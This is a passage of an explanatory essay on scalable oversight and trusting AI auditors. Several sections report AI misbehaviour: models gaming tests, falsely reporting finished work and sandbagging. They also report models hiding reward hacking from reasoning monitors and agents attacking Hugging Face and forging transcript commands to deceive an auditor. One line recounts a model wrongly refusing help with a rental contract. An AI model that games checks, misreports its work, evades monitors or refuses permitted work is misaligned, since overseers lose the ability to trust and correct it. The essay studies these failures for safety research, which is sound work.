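| One Qwen3 model, asked five times | 0.94–0.97 | 9.5–9.7% | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, asked five times | 0.66–0.71 | 7.0–7.4% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.33–0.44 | 3.9–4.9% | 2.0–2.5 |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.8% | 3.5 |

Even a modest correlation between judges severely limits how much evidence a jury can provide. As *K* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.21 a thousand judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. An official who hears that all ten auditors approved the water report has about as much evidence as if three or four independent ones had.

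The juries therefore improved accuracy little, if at all. Taking a majority of five answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel of nine judges scored 72.0%, while its best judge scored 71.8% alone. On another set, the best judge beat the panel. Laddha and colleagues found that three-member juries scored 0.06 percentage points higher than the best single judge, which is within noise, and that letting judges debate one another lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

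Mixing model families seems to help, but it doesn't make errors independent. The mixed juries had much lower correlations than the repeated samples, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no explanation for the shared errors in model family, prompt style or training seed. Family made a clear difference on one dataset, but even there the ten judges were worth only 3.4 independent votes.

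Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a completely different design would make different mistakes. They compared ordinary language models, which reason in writing before they decide, with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, three language models gave 252 verdicts, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have. With a second classifier, from another company, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors had been independent.

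Shared errors also undermine a common way to save money, which is to let a cheap auditor decide the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to an expensive one. The cheap auditor's confident errors never reach the expensive one, which would have repeated most of them anyway. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev and the low-priced language models, it gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. No jury in their study was significantly better than its best member.

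Some of these shared errors may come from wrong or debatable human labels. Every judge that disagrees with such a label is marked wrong on the same item, which inflates the measured correlation. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed with each other. The judges also repeated Jev's answer on some items where the raters were unanimous, so disputed labels probably don't explain all of the correlation, but the true correlations may still be somewhat lower than those in the table.

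### Sharing mistakes with the model under review

For oversight, the most important correlation is between the auditor's errors and the policy's. Suppose each is wrong on a fraction *p* of questions, and their errors have correlation ρ. When the policy is wrong, the probability that the auditor is also wrong is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, this probability is 10% when the errors are independent and 91% when ρ is 0.9. An auditor with 90% overall accuracy could therefore approve about nine in ten of the policy's mistakes, and a test of overall accuracy alone would not reveal this.

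No study described here measures this correlation for a policy and its judge. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies. If that pattern continues, replacing a weak auditor with a strong one may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for another model to catch.

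### Auditors that learn to please their graders

Somebody has to grade an auditor's work during training, and the auditor learns whatever earns a good grade. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers could stop rewarding their proof verifier for inventing faults because mathematicians could check its objections. In a subject where objections are harder to check, an auditor might learn to write long, careful-sounding reviews of sections it had not properly examined.

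One way to catch this would be to read the auditor's private reasoning, which may show that it skipped a check. Models' reasoning often does reveal such things. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's 2025 study of a model in training, found that a weaker model could detect reward hacking very effectively by reading the stronger model's reasoning, and much less well from its actions and outputs alone. But when the researchers put strong training pressure on the reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking.

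The same thing can happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

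Google's run was small and was not used to produce any released model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The case is only indirect evidence about auditors because the model was a policy. But developers train both with similar methods, and an auditor whose reasoning affects its reward has the same incentive to leave out anything its grader would penalize.

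Developers commonly let graders see a model's reasoning during training by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that this had happened with several of its recent models, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. The damage probably depends on how strongly the reward responds to what the model writes.

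### METR's AI analysts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark when about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the benchmark scored them. OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about what happens when people have to rely on AI auditors.

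The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of subagents. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

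The analysts made plain mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judged that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it showed the same bias more strongly, suggesting that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

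METR didn't notice its AI analysts lying, but wasn't confident that it would have. The model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading transcripts of that activity might encourage it to do so again.

The agents under investigation had also tried to deceive an AI auditor that they believed, apparently wrongly, would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They found a way to make one command appear in the transcript in place of another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. The forgeries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but METR acknowledged that a good enough forgery might not be detectable from the transcript.

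METR checked its analysts mainly by comparing samples of their work with the original records. This was hard because short extracts made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were often difficult to follow and buried the important findings. The investigators also revised their prompts, repeated some searches and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. In one search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the analysts reported ten cases, but only three to six were real.

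METR could do better where it had independent evidence for comparison. It obtained the exact times of 20 actions from OpenAI to test its reconstructed timeline. It also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, to find out how complete the transcripts were. Neither check could show whether the analysts had described the agents' motives fairly, and METR had to trust the analysts for much of that. Reading a sample of what the analysts reported can expose a false claim, but is much less likely to expose an important passage that they left out.

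## What could justify trusting a trained auditor?

METR's investigators could have assigned another AI model to look for whatever their analysts had left out, but they would then have needed a reason to trust that model. Using a third model to check it would have led to the same problem, so trust in an auditor has to rest at some point on something other than another auditor.

Trust in DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier ultimately rested on the mathematicians who graded the first examples. That works when someone can read a proof and tell whether it is right. For work that nobody can judge as well, researchers have proposed other grounds for trust, including incentives, testing, and the hope that skills learned on easy tasks carry over to hard ones.

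### Opponents with a reason to expose each other

If the rules of debate make dishonesty a losing strategy, an overseer could rely on those rules without assuming that the auditor or its opponent is honest by nature. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show for this to count as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

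Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. They then reset the data centre. A copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The argument that this is safe has four premises:

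1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can, so neither could earn much more by playing differently.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The premise about training could fail if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a debater might never try a strong counterargument that it wants to keep from people. One possible test is to fix the policy of one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

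Nobody can directly check the answers to hard research questions. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with M, the much larger process it is meant to speed up, in which a judge would examine every branch of the argument. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are mostly true. Prover-estimator debate was designed to supply the proof, but only for arguments that survive small errors. In an online comment, Irving adds that the prover must also be able to answer its own claims correctly.

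M can go wrong for reasons besides the biases judges share. Some true claims may be impossible to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which project will work. A debater could also use the same word in different senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees each branch separately wouldn't notice.

Setting debaters against each other removes the need to trust them, but the regress continues because we still have to trust the judge. In the safety case, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement, and it might misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but leave open whether the test would work for a very capable judge.

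To keep the error rate low in use, the developers continue training on the agent's new work. This is acceptable only if the stakes are low, meaning that ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions then grows at most in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*, so the bound on the average loss per decision is ten times smaller after 10,000 decisions than after 100.

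The last premise compares the number of errors with the number a saboteur would need. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run, that 0.5% of them are bad, and that sabotage needs 30 bad actions to succeed. The expected number of bad actions is ten, and if they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is under one in a million. But the average would also be 0.5% if every action were bad in one run out of 200 and none were bad in the others. The developer therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are. Buhl and colleagues also warn that separate runs might coordinate despite the resets.

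They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and later experiments support that judgement. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to bluff, so their training was far from a game in which both sides do best by being honest. Jiang and colleagues object more generally that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not be the same as getting closer to the truth. The safety case leaves this problem open, and its main value at present is that it identifies what somebody would have to prove.

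*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a finished system at deployment. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides how engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which covers training and continues into use. But the sketch works through only one hazard in detail, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape for separate arguments.

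### Small steps

Trust might instead pass from each model to a slightly more capable one, as in iterated amplification. In an older interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano said this might end with several copies of the current AI acting together as the overseer and the human's role becoming minimal.

This works only if the steps are small. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. If so, developers can test their methods at each scale and plan only for the next few. But the assumption is about how capabilities grow with those inputs, not how fast they grow over time, so if AI speeds up AI research, the steps could be small and still leave people very little time to respond between them.

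Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, doubts that small steps are enough. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Reed dates to 29 June 2026, he said he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, because none of the existing evidence comes from beyond that point. In his thought experiment, a perfectly aligned superintelligence could perhaps supervise its own earlier versions throughout training, and everything would go well. Developers have to work in the opposite order, starting with a weaker model that nobody knows to be good enough.

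Irving's other example is the board game Go. A program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, an amateur player, says he also gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents. This is a good argument against keeping the same overseer while the policy improves, but a weaker one against a chain in which the overseer improves too. The outcome of such a chain depends on whether each generation corrects small faults in the next or passes them on, and Irving thinks either could happen.

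### Testing the auditor on planted faults

A developer can also measure an auditor directly by planting faults in sound work and counting how many it misses. If its miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, it catches all *n* faults with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching all 300 planted faults is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor that catches all 300 therefore has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When an auditor misses none of *n* faults, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*.

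| Planted faults | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose 90% of the faults in real reports resemble those in the test, and the auditor misses 1% of them. If it misses all of the other 10%, which are of a kind nobody thought to plant, its real miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. This is a realistic worry, since CriticGPT learned to overlook errors that were rare among its planted bugs. Planting the same trick 300 times also doesn't provide 300 independent tests. The test also has to include sound reports, because an auditor that objected to everything would catch every planted fault.

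Training a policy against the auditor makes the test less representative of real work, because a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the auditor misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better exercise, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI assistance to find them. The researchers would record the type and severity of each error the second team missed. This can reveal tricks nobody would have listed, but only those the agent is able and willing to use.

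An auditor might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves an evaluation for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being evaluated. A human researcher would probably avoid that mistake, but other clues may be too subtle for a person to notice.

### Adjusting caution to the overseers' record

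Planted faults measure an auditor before use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust how much influence overseers have during use, according to what goes wrong. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U*. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker overseers also score every action, and the penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest value of

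*U* − λΔ,

where λ is the current level of caution.

For example, suppose an agent gives a code change a score of 10 and the baseline a score of 2. Two overseers score the change 3 and 5, and both score the baseline 1, so Δ is 2 + 4 = 6. The system makes the change if 10 − 6λ is greater than 2, which means λ must be below about 1.33.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which here is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and updates its caution by

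λ(new) = λ(old) + η(ℓ − α).

The target rate of bad outcomes is α, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With a 5% target, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.95η and each good outcome lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen good outcomes cancel one bad one, so λ keeps rising as long as more than one outcome in 20 is bad. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes meets the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually removes the harm.

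The method was tested on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent set up to be misaligned. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that record unethical acts, it greatly reduced violations while preserving most of the agent's score. In both tests, the violation rate came close to the target.

That is a stronger guarantee than most oversight methods offer, but it requires someone to observe the losses. A failed software test is easy to see, but a misleading water report may never produce a visible failure, or may produce one only after the city has rebuilt its plants. If another AI auditor supplies the losses and misses half the bad outcomes, a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%. At least one overseer must also score a bad action differently from the baseline, or the action gets no penalty at any value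 of λ. A 5% rate of bad outcomes is acceptable only if none of them is catastrophic.

### Verdicts that carry their own evidence

An overseer needs much less trust in an auditor if she can check its verdict herself. For example, an auditor can name an input on which a program fails, or point to page 41 and the opening dates of two water plants. If the program does fail on that input, or the dates do differ, it no longer matters whether the auditor is honest or how it found the fault.

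A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. Irving says that people often guess an answer and work out the reasons afterwards, and he expects AI systems to do the same. An explanation written afterwards is still useful if it contains evidence that supports the verdict regardless of how the model reached it.

Approvals are also harder to support than objections. An auditor can prove that a program is faulty by finding one input on which it fails, but even a thousand successful tests could miss a fault. A formal proof can support an approval if the task allows one. But for most reports, an auditor that finds no problems can only list what it checked, and the official still has to trust that the list is complete.

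### Models built for oversight

In July 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, proposed an auditor designed around this kind of evidence (Steinhardt 2026, *Foundation Models for Oversight*). The auditor would answer questions about another model, such as whether that model hides its abilities during tests. It would turn each question into a short program that runs an experiment on the model, then find cases that meet the program's criterion. A person could run the program to confirm those cases.

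In Steinhardt's example, the program generates 20 tasks of one kind and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a possible case of sandbagging. The assistant searches for the kinds of task that produce such a gap.

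The assistant would train on many of these programs, seeing some of each program's outputs and learning to predict the others, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning would then reward it for solving harder oversight problems that have verified answers, and a final stage would teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. Transluce plans to generate many of the programs from published research papers and to scale up in stages. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program shows what it outputs.

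That is true of the output, but the program might measure the wrong thing. In the sandbagging example, one language model writes the tasks and another judges the replies, so the measurement still depends on trained auditors. If the judge scores long replies higher and the model writes less when it sees the label, the program will report a gap even when the replies are equally good. A model that recognises the tasks as tests without the label might hold back on both versions, and then the gap would disappear.

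Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined question about oversight can be turned into such a program. Even if that is right, someone has to decide whether a given program captures the question. A person can read twenty lines of code and object to them, which is an advantage over a verdict alone. But the proposal is a research plan, supported so far by worked examples and not by a trained assistant that has passed tests. It is also designed for questions about a model's behaviour, not for questions such as whether a water report is correct.

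### From easy tasks to hard ones

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by training an auditor on work that people can grade and relying on its training to generalise to work they can't. Irving says that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, held a similar view when they worked together at OpenAI, believing that a model trained on enough good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up.

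Irving cites OpenAI research in which training on a range of good behaviour improved other behaviour too. In a well-known study of "emergent misalignment", researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to express admiration for dictators. Both results suggest that models learn connected sets of traits, so an auditor's honesty on easy tasks may well affect its behaviour on hard ones, but neither shows how far the connection holds.

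Irving was wary because of his work around 2022 on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. It had learned to answer factual questions without being racist, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would make fewer such mistakes. Irving partly agreed, but said that a current Claude model had just refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. Among auditors, the process verifiers described earlier often did badly on problems harder than those they had trained on.

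Bowkis and colleagues add that success on some fuzzy tasks is weak evidence that a model can handle tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Models write well, for example, but developers can train for good writing directly because people can recognise it, even though no program can score it.

They use two related tasks to explain the problem. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. It may learn a lot about what makes models honest. But if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training rewards it for predicting flawed results. The developers also can't grade its experimental designs to find out whether the skill carried over.

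Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or get better at judging the hard task. The second option is scalable oversight, so relying on generalisation may bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. Relying on generalisation could still save work, because developers would need scalable oversight only to check that the skill had carried over, not to supply every training reward.

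### Misleading safety assessments without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to a plan that combines several of the ideas above. In this plan, AI agents and human researchers study how to align the next model, then estimate the probability that it is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, the next model joins the research and helps assess its own successor. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the debate safety case a year earlier.

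Their main claim is that this can fail even if no agent is scheming. The assessment could look convincing, survive careful human review and still be badly wrong. Earlier in 2026, developers' tests showed models overstating their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch many such errors now, but they may catch fewer as the tasks become harder to check.

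One difficulty is that developers can't safely test whether a possibly dangerous model would cause a disaster if given the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how well those results apply to the real model. In physics, a later experiment usually exposes a bad judgement of this kind, but here the mistake might not come to light until a misaligned AI has been deployed.

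Splitting the assessment into parts still requires judgement. For one part, people might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is to the large model under review. Experts could reasonably disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but whether people do is an open question.

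The other difficulty is combining the parts. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. In an invented calculation, the odds start even and each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the final odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

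0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%,

about a hundred times higher, although none of the papers contains a mistake in its own reasoning.

A reviewer who knows about the shared theory can allow for it, but other connections may be hidden, or may appear only when a new model arrives. For instance, if that model learns to manipulate its own training, the arguments in every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. The debate safety case suggested that several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws. The later paper explains why independent arguments may be hard to find when all the arguments come from the same models, people and assumptions.

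Existing protocols don't solve this. Debate usually treats an answer as a chain of claims that support a conclusion, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that depend on one another. Asking an agent to choose a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much information the new studies preserved. People would have less to read, but the new studies could repeat a mistake shared across the original research.

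Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has many of the same problems. They expect AI research to be worse because there will be more of it, its errors will look less familiar, and the models producing it will share weights and training data. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much worse AI research would be. The argument shows that the absence of scheming isn't sufficient for trust, but not that an automated research programme would usually reach the wrong conclusion.

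### Whether anyone can solve this

Experts disagree about whether any of these answers could work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving debated the question for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such systems would probably be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by naming beliefs they thought the other would reject and holding up a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

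Irving disagrees even though he isn't confident in current methods. In his June interview, he said that none of them definitely works at scale, and that obfuscated arguments threaten amplification and training on AI feedback as well as debate. He also said that today's models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, so little can be learned about much stronger debaters from experiments with them. He thinks AI development should slow down now.

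He is more hopeful about research that companies neglect, especially theory. Resolution is working on six areas, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of models' personas, and needs only a few to succeed. A useful result might be a proof that one training method fails in a simplified setting and another works. Companies could then test whether the same is true of large models. AI can help produce such results because a program can check a proof. Judging whether the simplified setting captures the real danger is harder. If Yudkowsky is right, existing institutions couldn't turn even a promising idea like this into a working solution.

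Christiano, who helped invent both debate and amplification, sees a limited role for better auditors. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces a November interview with him by summarising his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI itself.

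There may be little time for this. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. His hope also depends on the kind of automated research that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. Better graders would matter a great deal to that plan even if they worked for only a few generations of models, because those models would have to do the safety research and somebody would have to check whether their results were right.
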